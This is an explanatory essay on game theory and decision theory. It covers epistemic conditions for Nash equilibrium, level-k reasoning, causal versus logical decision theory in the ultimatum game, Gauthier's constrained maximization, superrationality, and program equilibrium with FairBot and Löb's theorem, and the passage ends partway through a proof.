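Suppose Ann and Bob each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both options are rationalizable, because A is the best response to A and B is the best response to B.

If Ann thinks Bob will choose A with probability *p*, A is worth 2*p* to her and B is worth 1 − *p*. She should choose A if *p* is above 1/3 and B if it is below. Her conjecture doesn't need to be precise. If she has no idea what Bob will do and gives each option a probability of one half, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, so she chooses A.

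Common knowledge of rationality allows both players to choose B and get 1 each, even though both prefer the outcome in which they choose A. Ann may expect Bob to choose B because she thinks he expects B from her, and she may think he expects this because he thinks she expects B from him, and so on. Everyone in this chain of beliefs maximizes expected utility, and every belief in it can be true. To exclude this outcome, we would need a further principle that doesn't follow from maximizing expected utility, for example that rational players always choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone.

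In matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match, the procedure again removes nothing. Ann can show heads because she expects Bob to show heads. Bob would show heads if he expected Ann to show tails, Ann would show tails if she expected Bob to show tails, and Bob would show tails if he expected Ann to show heads. This returns to Ann showing heads, so the circle of beliefs justifies both heads and tails for each player.

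In the coordination game, both players can be certain of each other's move and both be right. But if Ann and Bob are both rational and each is certain of what the other will show in matching pennies, at least one of them is wrong, because a rational player who correctly foresaw a loss would have switched.

### What players must know to reach a Nash equilibrium

Rational players can choose rationalizable strategies because of mistaken conjectures. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players have to know about each other for a Nash equilibrium to result, where "know" means "assign probability 1 to".

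If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player chooses a best response to the others' actual choices. The players don't have to know that the others are rational.

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with the coordination game that pays 2 if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B. Rowena and Colin both choose B, each is certain that the other will, and both are rational. But Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin considers her equally likely to choose A or B. If he did, B would be worth only 0.5 to him and A would be worth 1, so choosing B would be irrational. As Kadane and Larkey would expect, Rowena can still choose her best response because she is certain of Colin's move, even though she is unsure whether he is rational.

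Players usually don't know each other's moves, so Aumann and Brandenburger's main results concern conjectures about those moves. In a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. A mixed strategy for Bob here represents Ann's uncertainty about what he will do, so Bob doesn't have to randomize.

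The proof starts with any option that Colin thinks Rowena might choose. He knows that she is rational, and knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, so this option must be a best response to her conjecture. By the same reasoning, every option that Rowena thinks Colin might choose must be a best response to his conjecture about her. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, which makes the pair an equilibrium.

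For example, suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and Ann wins if the pennies match. If Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will show heads, she will show heads. Bob knows her conjecture and knows that she is rational, so he is certain that she will show heads, and he will show tails. Ann knows his conjecture and knows that he is rational, so she should be certain that he will show tails. This contradicts her original 60%. Any other pair of conjectures leads to a similar contradiction, unless both players think heads and tails are equally likely.

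Even players who know each other's conjectures can't always predict what will happen. In the coordination game, the conjectures can form three equilibria: both players are certain the other will choose A, both are certain the other will choose B, or each thinks the other will choose A with probability 1/3. In the third case, each player expects a payoff of 2/3 from either option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Ann may then choose A while Bob chooses B. They both get nothing, although they meet all the theorem's conditions.

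With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a *common prior*, which means that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. As before, everyone must know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational.

One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why the common prior matters. Rowena and Colin play a version of matching pennies, and a third player, Matt, can either take 2 or bet that their coins will match. The bet pays 3 if they match and 0 if they don't. Everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the coins were independent, the bet would be worth 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. But he thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it.

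In this example, rationality and all three players' conjectures are common knowledge, and the players agree about Rowena and Colin considered separately. Yet the conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium, because in the only equilibrium Matt refuses the bet. Matt believes the two coins are connected, while Rowena and Colin don't, and no difference in information explains this disagreement.

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, since players can reach one by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger show with examples that none of the conditions can be dropped from the theorems. Even the two-player theorem requires the players to know each other's conjectures as well as each other's rationality.

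### Where a conjecture could come from

Players who move simultaneously don't see each other's choices, so it isn't obvious how either could know what the other will do, let alone what the other expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Tan and Werlang among the first to raise this worry.

Aumann and Brandenburger suggest one way a player could come to know another's conjecture. A woman buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, so she knows his conjecture about her. He may not know that she knows it, but the two-player theorem doesn't require him to. They say they don't want to make too much of this story, which is meant only to show that such knowledge is possible.

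Convention is a more familiar source of these beliefs. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road want to both keep left or both keep right, and they don't care which. Drivers in Britain expect others to keep left and drivers in France expect them to keep right, although neither group is more rational. A visitor who knew only that the local drivers were rational wouldn't know which side to choose.

Players without a convention may still be able to use a *focal point*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out, so that each player expects the other to notice it and to expect the same in return. The even split is an obvious candidate in the demand game, and the higher payoff may make A stand out in the coordination game. In the version where both good outcomes pay 1, the payoffs don't make either option stand out, but the options' names might. For example, if the choice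 were between meeting at a station's main entrance and at one of its side doors, most people would probably choose the main entrance.

Focal points are one explanation of equilibrium selection, or how players come to expect one equilibrium rather than another. But a player who relies on a focal point assumes that the opponent notices the same things she does. This assumption is about how the opponent thinks, and it doesn't follow from the opponent's payoffs or rationality. A computer program given only a table of payoffs could be perfectly rational and still have no data showing that one option was called "main entrance".

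A common prior doesn't select an equilibrium either. It requires the players to start with the same probabilities but doesn't specify which ones. Ann and Bob have a common prior if both start out certain that everyone will choose A, and also if both start out certain that everyone will choose B.

Dekel and Siniscalchi think that learning may justify Nash equilibrium better than the epistemic conditions do, because these conditions are often very strong. They add that results like Aumann and Brandenburger's are useful when we know only something general about the players' beliefs and want to know what follows for their play. If we already know everything a player believes, we can work out her best responses directly and don't need to check whether she meets a theorem's conditions.

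This is a fair description of what epistemic game theory offers a player. Once she has a conjecture, she can choose a move by calculating expected utilities, but the theory doesn't determine which conjecture she should hold. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will choose A with probability 0.4, and Bob thinks Ann will choose A with probability 0.3. Ann chooses A, Bob chooses B, and both get nothing, even though neither has broken any rule of rationality and their probabilities were close.

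### Limited depth of reasoning

Some models provide a conjecture by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent and picks either at random or something that stands out. This behaviour is called the anchor. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels.

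For example, a large group of people each name a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is about 50, so level-1 players name 33 and level-2 players name 22. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, note that these models fit many laboratory results that standard equilibrium analysis misses, such as the finding that bidders in auctions often overlook the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

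The predictions depend heavily on what level-0 players are assumed to do. In the coordination game that pays 2 or 1, players at every higher level choose A if level-0 players choose between A and B with equal probability, but B if level-0 players choose B out of habit. In matching pennies, the player's own level also matters. If both players would show heads at level 0, Ann shows heads at level 1, tails at levels 2 and 3, and heads again at levels 4 and 5. Bob can't use this model to predict Ann's choice unless he knows her level.

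A level-2 player may stop after two steps of reasoning because she can't think any further, or because she believes her opponent takes only one step, so she sees no need to go on. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu 2024) develops the second interpretation, in which players could reason without limit. A level-*k* player believes that the opponent has a lower level and that a level-0 opponent chooses at random, and it is common belief that players think this way. Liu proves that such a player never needs more than *k* steps.

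A player may need fewer steps of reasoning. When only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so everyone above level 0 names 0 after a single step. Liu also finds that her model and the usual cognitive hierarchy model almost always predict the same behaviour. An experimenter therefore can't tell from people's choices alone whether they are unable to reason further or just think it is unnecessary.

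Liu and Ziegler separate the two readings by tracking both a player's level and how many steps of reasoning the player carries out. In the game with three rows and three columns, a classic level-2 Ann is sure that Bob is at level 1. A level-1 Bob is rational, so he never chooses Right, and Ann should never choose Bottom. But she discovers this only by carrying out the second step. If she stops after one step, she hasn't yet worked out what a level-1 Bob would do, and Bottom is still possible. Liu and Ziegler prove that the classic predictions follow only if a level-*k* player reasons through at least *k* steps.

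Liu and Ziegler also consider much weaker assumptions, which keep only the idea that players expect their opponents to be at lower levels. Even a level-9 Ann could then choose Bottom, because she might think that Bob is at level 0 and that level-0 players choose Right. They prove in general that if we allow every possible anchor, a player at any level above 0 could choose any option that is a best response to some conjecture. Learning that a rational opponent is at level 9 therefore rules out no options beyond those her rationality already rules out, unless we also know something about the anchor or about which levels she expects to face.

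## The view that "rational" covers several decision procedures

Even a proposer who knows the responder's payoffs and beliefs may be unable to predict whether it will accept an offer of $1. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate the expected utility of an act, so two responders can both maximize expected utility and answer the same offer differently. On this view, "it is a rational agent" is an incomplete description unless the speaker also names the agent's decision theory.

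### Three ways to evaluate an act

An agent finds the expected utility of an act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, then adding the results. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online encyclopedia article, traces the disagreement to what "given the act" means. Most people agree that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did. Far fewer agree that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. In the first case, we suppose we learn that Oswald is innocent and ask what else must be true. In the second, we imagine that he acted differently and ask what would have followed.

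*Evidential decision theory* evaluates acts in the first way, and *causal decision theory* in the second. Suppose a parasite carried by some cats makes infected people fonder of cats. A woman meets a cat that she knows is healthy. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she has the parasite, but petting the cat would be evidence that she is infected, raising her estimate to 20%. Being healthy is worth $100 to her, being infected is worth nothing, and petting the cat is worth $1. An evidential reasoner values petting at $81 and walking away at $90, so she walks away. A causal reasoner sees that petting a healthy cat can't infect her. She values petting at $91 and walking away at $90, so she pets the cat.

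*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out one of a newer family of proposals called *logical decision theory*. The agent it describes treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output would lead to the best result. Two calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if someone else runs or accurately predicts the agent's decision procedure, the agent takes into account that their outputs will match.

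Yudkowsky and Soares show how decision procedures can disagree with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets $1,001,000, and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting always earns her $1,000 more. A logical reasoner cooperates, because her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. An evidential reasoner also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate. These last two reasoners disagree about whether to pet a cat when a harmful parasite makes people fond of cats but petting them doesn't cause infection. The evidential reasoner refuses, because petting the cat would be evidence that she is infected. The logical reasoner pets it, because the parasite doesn't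 predict or copy her decision.

### The ultimatum game, pair by pair

A causal responder accepts an offer of $1, because accepting leaves it $1 richer than refusing. An evidential responder also accepts. It might have liked to be the sort of agent that gets better offers, but it has already seen the offer, so refusing can't be evidence that it will be offered more. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that a proposer who knows the responder follows one of these theories offers $1.

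A logical responder compares complete plans for answering the eleven possible offers. A plan the proposer can predict also affects the offer. "Accept any positive offer" leads to an offer of $1, while "refuse anything under $9" leads to an offer of $9, because the proposer would rather keep $1 than nothing. Demanding all $10 is less reliable, because the proposer would get nothing either way and so have no reason to make the offer.

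| | Causal or evidential responder | Logical responder |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal or evidential proposer** | Offers $1, which the responder accepts | Offers $9, which the responder accepts |
| **Logical proposer** | Offers $1, which the responder accepts | No agreed solution |

The table assumes that the players know each other's decision procedures. Suppose instead that a causal proposer thinks the responder is equally likely to be causal or logical. If a logical responder would refuse anything under $9, the proposer does best by offering $1, which earns it $9 half the time, or $4.50 on average. It would offer $9 only if it were more than 8/9 sure that the responder was logical. A logical responder who knows this would set its minimum at $5. The proposer would then offer $5, because keeping $5 for certain is better than averaging $4.50. A minimum of $6 would leave the proposer only $4, so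 it would go back to offering $1. How much a logical responder can demand therefore depends on how sure the proposer is that the responder is logical.

The proposer also has to be responding to the plan. In the comments on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a LessWrong post, one reader describes a program that always offers 5% of the money. A logical responder should accept, because no plan would make this program offer more. Yudkowsky says it would be silly, for the same reason, to refuse the "offer" of a field that yields less grain than one would like.

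If both players are logical, each wants to set a plan that the other takes as fixed. The responder would like to refuse anything under $9. But a proposer who gives in to that plan encourages the responder to adopt it, so the proposer has a reason not to give in. The proposer would like to offer $1 whatever the responder plans, and the responder has a similar reason not to accept. According to Yudkowsky, nobody has derived a formal solution to this case.

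### A rule for refusing low offers

Yudkowsky suggests an informal solution. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. It shouldn't refuse every offer below $5, because two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness, say $5 and $4.99, would then get nothing. But it shouldn't accept every offer below $5 either, because a proposer who predicted this would offer less. So the responder accepts $5 or more for certain, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

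*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

If the proposer offers $4 and tries to keep $6, the responder accepts with probability (5/6)^1.01, or about 83.2%, so the proposer expects 6 × 0.832 = $4.99 and the responder expects 4 × 0.832 = $3.33. Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32 because he rounds the probability to 83% first. If the proposer offers $1, the responder accepts with probability (5/9)^1.01, or about 55.2%, so the proposer expects $4.97 and the responder expects $0.55.

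| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The exponent makes offers below $5 worse for the proposer. If it were exactly 1, the chance of acceptance would be 5 / (10 − *q*), and since the proposer keeps 10 − *q* when the responder accepts, it would expect $5 from every offer up to $5. With an exponent of 1.01, it expects slightly less than $5 from any offer below $5. Offering more than $5 doesn't help the proposer either, because the responder already accepts $5 for certain.

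A higher exponent would punish low offers more severely, but it would also make disagreements about fairness more costly. With an exponent of 2 rather than 1.01, the responder would accept $4 only 69% of the time and expect $2.78 from that offer instead of $3.33. With 1.01, a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair still has a 99.8% chance of having that offer accepted.

However, the mild version works only if the proposer is almost certain that the responder uses it. Yudkowsky gives an example in which most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, but some "doves" accept it with a probability of 90%. If more than 1 in 14 responders are doves, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. The rule with an exponent of 1.01 is even easier to exploit. Compared with offering $5, a proposer who offers $3 loses less than 2 cents on average if the responder follows the rule, but gains $2 if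 the responder always accepts, so offering $3 is worthwhile if just 1 responder in 100 always accepts. With an exponent of 2, more than 40% would have to always accept.

The proposer needs a way to resist excessive demands too. Suppose somebody designs a responder to refuse anything under $9. Yudkowsky suggests the proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that it gets no more than $4.95 on average. Nobody would then gain by building such a responder instead of one that accepts $5.

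### Where "fair" comes from

A responder can use the rule to defend a fair share, but the rule doesn't define what share is fair. To defend $8, a responder could replace the 5 in the formula with 2, the amount left for the proposer. A proposer that offered $8 would keep $2 for certain, while one that offered $5 would succeed only about 40% of the time and expect $1.98. A proposer that knows this rule and maximizes its expected gain will therefore offer $8. One commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* makes the general point that responders can choose refusal probabilities that make almost any division the proposer's best option.

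Yudkowsky mentions the Shapley value as one possible source for the $5 figure. This standard formula for dividing a group's earnings gives each member the average of what they would add across every order in which the members could join one at a time. In the ultimatum game, the first player to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player's average is $5. But a responder who is told only that the proposer is rational can't infer that it uses this formula.

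Self-interested agents who choose a plan before knowing their roles have no reason to favour the even split unless they prefer a smaller risk. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* proposes offering half as the proposer and refusing less than half as the responder, which works well if the opponent has made the same plan. If both players instead plan to offer $2 and refuse anything less, and each role is equally likely, each player gets $8 half the time and $2 the other half. This averages $5, the same as the even split, and so does a plan built on any other amount. The post itself relies on 50/50 being a focal point.

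Yudkowsky also thinks fairness works like a focal point here. If everyone resists demands above what they consider fair, nobody gains by claiming more or less than what others think is their fair share. This would keep a shared standard of fairness stable once the players had one, but other standards would be just as stable.

In a real negotiation, the players may not know how much there is to divide. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. A price of $6,500 would split the gain evenly, but a buyer who claims that the car is worth only $7,000 to her might get it for $6,000. Yudkowsky developed his rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that a bargaining solution can't both avoid waste and give the players no reason to lie about their utilities. To keep the incentives stable, the rule allows some waste, since both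 players sometimes get nothing.

### Commitments and visible dispositions

Refusing small offers to get bigger ones is an older idea. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of her own options, as long as the other side knows she has done so. This doesn't require a new decision theory. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives an example, adapted here to a $10 game. Before the game, the responder signs a contract to pay a friend $20 if she accepts less than $9. Accepting $1 would leave her $19 worse off, so she would refuse it, and a proposer who knows about the contract offers $9.

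A causal responder needs the friend to enforce the contract. She couldn't just promise to burn $20 after accepting a low offer, because burning the money would then gain her nothing. A logical responder can use the same strategy without a contract if the proposer can predict it. In both cases the proposer may try to commit first.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier proposed something between a contract and a logical decision procedure. His *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people who seem to have the same disposition and defects against everyone else, while a *straightforward maximizer* always does whatever benefits it most at the time. MacIntosh summarizes the argument in *Two Gauthiers?* as saying that acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because people who have it do better with one another, and that once someone has it, acting on it is rational too.

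This works only if people are at least what Gauthier called "translucent", meaning that others can partly see their dispositions. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximizers, half are straightforward maximizers, and everyone recognizes a stranger's disposition 80% of the time. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $11 and the other gets nothing. Two constrained maximizers average $8.20 each, because they sometimes mistake each other for straightforward ones. When the two types meet, the constrained maximizer averages 80 cents and the straightforward one averages $3. Two straightforward maximizers get $1 each. Overall, constrained maximizers average $4.50 and straightforward ones average $2. In this population, constrained maximizers do better if people recognize each other's dispositions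 more than 55% of the time.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, but concludes that it is still defective. He thinks it may apply only to a single person who joins a population that follows simple rules and doesn't choose rationally. The example above takes the half-and-half mixture as given, but if everyone else is also choosing a disposition, the newcomer has to predict their choices. She earns more by being constrained if everyone else is constrained ($8.20 rather than $3), and more by being straightforward if everyone else is straightforward ($1 rather than 80 cents). Choosing a disposition is therefore a coordination game with two equilibria, and she can't predict which one the others will reach just from knowing that they are rational.

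According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier concludes that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another choice would yield more, but defends a separate account of which schemes are fair. A proposer who learned that a responder was a constrained maximizer would therefore also need to know that account to work out the lowest offer the responder would accept.

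### Whether refusing can be rational

Causal decision theorists agree that committing to refuse low offers can be useful. They reply that a contract or a visible disposition changes the game, because it adds an earlier move or alters what the responder wants. In their view, the usefulness of committing doesn't show that a responder with no such commitment should refuse $1, because the proposer has already made the offer and the responder can only have $1 or nothing.

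Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, develops this criticism in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Functional decision theory tells the victim not to pay, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who wouldn't pay. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the threat has been made, because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

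Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their agents end up richer, but whether this is true depends on how we measure success. Suppose a proposer identifies the responder's decision theory correctly 99% of the time, and offers $9 to responders it thinks are logical and $1 to those it thinks are causal. A logical responder who refuses anything under $9 averages $8.91 over many games. A causal responder averages $1.08, because the proposer sometimes misreads it and offers $9. But if we compare only responders offered $1, the causal one gets $1 and the logical one gets nothing. Schwarz prefers to compare how agents do in the same situation, however they came to be in it. He thinks selfish causal agents generally do better by that standard.

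He also describes a case in which logical agents seem to do worse overall. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had advised against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children. A causal agent in his position would stay childless and have a better life.

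Logical decision theory also isn't fully defined. A logical agent has to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave an output it doesn't actually give. Since the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like asking what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could infer both that refusing $1 leads to a $9 offer and that it leads to no offer at all. According to Arbital, logical decision theorists have methods for particular kinds of problem but no general one.

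Schwarz thinks a simpler way to design agents who resist exploitation is to give them different preferences. For example, a causal responder who would give up $5 to punish a stingy proposer will refuse an offer of $1. But a proposer who knew only how much money the responder could gain would be wrong about the responder's payoffs. The players in the ultimatum game as defined here care only about money, so this solution changes the game, just as a contract does.

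Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend logical decision theory, reject the charge that these problems simply reward irrational people. They agree that it would be unfair to reward agents for how they reach a decision, for example by paying only those who decide by picking the first option in alphabetical order. But the proposer in the ultimatum game cares only about what the responder will do, so any responder that will predictably refuse the smaller offer can get the larger one.

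One reader of Schwarz's post argued that a responder who faces a perfect predictor can't end up refusing a low offer, because the predictor would have foreseen the refusal and offered more. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. Another reader suggested that an agent can't be sure whether it is the real one or a hypothetical version in the predictor's mind, whose choice determines what the real one will face. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real.

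Arbital adds that causal agents are inconsistent over time. Before the proposer reads her, a causal responder might pay $1 for a contract that penalizes her for accepting less than $9. If the proposer misread her and offered $1 anyway, she would then pay up to $1 to get out of the contract. A logical agent never needs the contract, because it already acts the way it would have wanted to commit to acting. On this view, "useful irrationality" doesn't exist, because a useful pattern of choices is rational.

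Some philosophers respond that a procedure can be rational to adopt without always producing the rational act. One reader made this point to Elias Schmied, who writes about decision theory, and compared it with the dispute over whether utilitarians should judge single acts or general rules. Schmied replied that defenders of logical theories make the stronger claim that refusing is the correct act even at the moment it costs money.

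This question matters a great deal to a responder deciding what to do, but a proposer doesn't need to answer it. The proposer needs to know only how this particular responder will decide. If the responder follows causal decision theory, it would accept $1, so offering $9 wastes $8. If it predictably refuses anything under $9, offering $1 leaves the proposer with nothing.

### Whether rational players must choose alike

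Some people think that a player needn't ask which decision theory a rational opponent follows, because all rational agents use the same procedure. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, argues that two rational players who face the same payoffs will make the same choice, so either both cooperate or both defect. It concludes that they will cooperate, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*.

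The conclusion contradicts the standard dominance argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that, by this argument, two "rational" players end up worse off than two "irrational" ones could. Rational players who choose alike may both defect, so symmetry alone doesn't determine whether they cooperate. They reach cooperation only if each player also treats her own choice as settling what the other will do.

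We can work out how strong this connection must be for Ann to cooperate. Suppose Bob will cooperate with probability *a* if she cooperates and *b* if she defects. With the payoffs used above, cooperating is worth 10*a* dollars to her and defecting is worth 1 + 10*b*. She should cooperate only if *a* is more than 0.1 higher than *b*. If Bob's choice is independent of hers, *a* and *b* are equal and she should defect. If Bob has an 80% chance of matching her choice, whichever she makes, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, so cooperating is worth $8 and defecting is worth $3. She breaks even when the chance of a match is 55%. The LessWrong post uses prison sentences of 0, 1, 2 or 3 years, which raise the break-even chance to 75%.

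A causal decision theorist objects to letting the probability of Bob's choice depend on Ann's choice when hers can't affect his. Hammond (2008) describes players as thinking "quasi-magically" when they act as if their own behaviour changed what others are disposed to do, although they don't believe it does. He finds that such "rational folly" can sustain cooperation in a game with many identical players, but standard game theory rules it out.

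Even someone who accepts the calculation needs a reason to expect a strong connection. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate one by making the players psychological twins. The LessWrong post argues that if both players are rational, their decision processes are replicas of each other. This doesn't follow if "rational" only means maximizing expected utility. A causal agent and a logical agent can both maximize expected utility, yet the causal one will defect while the logical one cooperates.

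Defining only one of these theories as rational wouldn't be enough either. Suppose we copy a program that cooperates with every rational opponent, and add one line that makes the copy defect against the original. The copy gets $11 if the original cooperates. We could say that the copy isn't rational, but then the original would have to read its opponent's program and check for that line before it could tell whether the opponent is rational.

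Hofstadter tested superrationality on twenty of his friends, as Arbital recounts. Players who cooperated received $3 for every other cooperator, while those who defected received $5 for every cooperator and $1 for every other defector. Each player would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated, compared with $19 if everyone had defected. In his letter to the players, Hofstadter hinted heavily at the symmetry argument by telling them that they were all about equally bright.

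Five of the first seven to reply defected, and the final totals were fourteen defectors and six cooperators. (Arbital accidentally swaps the two totals, but says they match the early replies.) The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. The friends had the same information and a strong hint, but they didn't all reason the same way. Cooperating would have paid only if a player's choice matched those of at least seven of the other nineteen, even if all the rest defected.

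The symmetry argument also depends on equal payoffs. Suppose Ann's payoffs stay the same, but Bob now gets $4 if both cooperate and $3 if both defect.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $10 | $4 |
| Both defect | $1 | $3 |
| Only Ann defects | $11 | $0 |
| Only Bob defects | $0 | $11 |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But even if they use the same procedure, they now give it different inputs, so it may give them different answers. Suppose both believe there is an 80% chance that their choices will match. Ann expects $8 from cooperating and $3 from defecting, so she cooperates. Bob expects $3.20 from cooperating and $4.60 from defecting, so he defects. Their choices differ, though both thought they would probably match. Bob would cooperate only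 if he thought the chance of a match was above about 92%, and using the same procedure as Ann no longer gives him a reason to think so.

The players could instead look for a joint plan that is good for both. In the original game, the best plan that treats them alike is for both to cooperate. In the new game, their positions differ, so a plan need not treat them alike. If both always cooperate, Ann gets $10 and Bob gets $4. If Ann always cooperates and Bob does so 80% of the time, Ann averages $8 and Bob averages $5.40. Both players do better under either plan than under mutual defection, but Ann prefers the first plan and Bob the second. To choose between the plans, the players need a shared standard of fairness, as two logical agents do in the ultimatum game.

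## The view that the opponent's program must be known

A player who knows the opponent's payoffs, beliefs and decision theory may still be unsure whether the opponent will apply that theory correctly. The most direct remedy is to give each player the other's complete algorithm. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, suggested that if we model players as computing machines, we can suppose they exchange their Gödel numbers before the game. A machine's Gödel number is a whole number that encodes its entire program.

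Binmore objected to theories in which rational players consider only opponents who reason as they do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) quotes his comparison of such players to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. Binmore thought that a rational player should also be able to exploit bad play. If the statement "the opponent is rational" is false, a player cannot tell from it what mistakes to expect, but a player who has the opponent's program can look for them in the code.

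Binmore regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, even for machines that had exchanged their programs. Other researchers have used the same kind of exchange to make cooperation stable.

### Games between programs

In a *program game*, each player submits a program without seeing the others' programs. Each program then reads the text of the others and outputs a move in an ordinary game, and the players get the payoffs for those moves. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which means that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The moves that the programs output need not form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

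The definition relies on the idea, which Tennenholtz credits to von Neumann, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. It also requires every program to stop and output a move, whatever it reads. Tennenholtz guarantees this by using a simple programming language without loops. A player who submits an invalid program gets a payoff worse than any in the game.

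In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this program forms an equilibrium with itself: "If the opponent's program has the same text as this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." R. Preston McAfee proposed it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, before Tennenholtz used it. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein et al.) says that McAfee and Howard worked independently. McAfee wrote the program as a formula in the theory of computation, and Howard in BASIC.

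If Ann and Bob both submit this copy-checker, both programs cooperate and each player gets $10. If Ann submits anything else, even a copy altered to defect against the original, Bob's program finds a difference and defects, so she gets $1 at most. Ann's choice of program therefore affects what Bob's program does, whereas the usual argument for defecting assumes that Bob's move is independent of Ann's.

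But any other difference has the same effect. If Bob adds a comment to his copy, or writes it in Python when Ann's is in C++, both programs defect and each player gets $1. Ann could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to anticipate each of them. Two players who want to cooperate this way have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and being rational isn't enough for them to work out which text to use.

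### Cooperating because of a proof

Ann needs to know only whether Bob's program will cooperate, not whether it matches hers. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called *FairBot*, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent's program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

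When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in unpublished work, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The outcome isn't obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both searches for a proof should fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, and around 95% predicted that they would defect.

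Löb's theorem applies to any system of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic. If the axioms prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", they also prove X. Surprisingly, this means that consistent axioms can't prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for every statement X. If they proved it for "1 + 1 = 3", they would also prove that 1 + 1 = 3.

The argument for two FairBots works even if different people wrote the two programs. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The symbol □ means "there is a proof that", and an arrow means "if … then".

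1. **□A → B, and □B → A.** Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one will. We can prove this from the text of the two programs.
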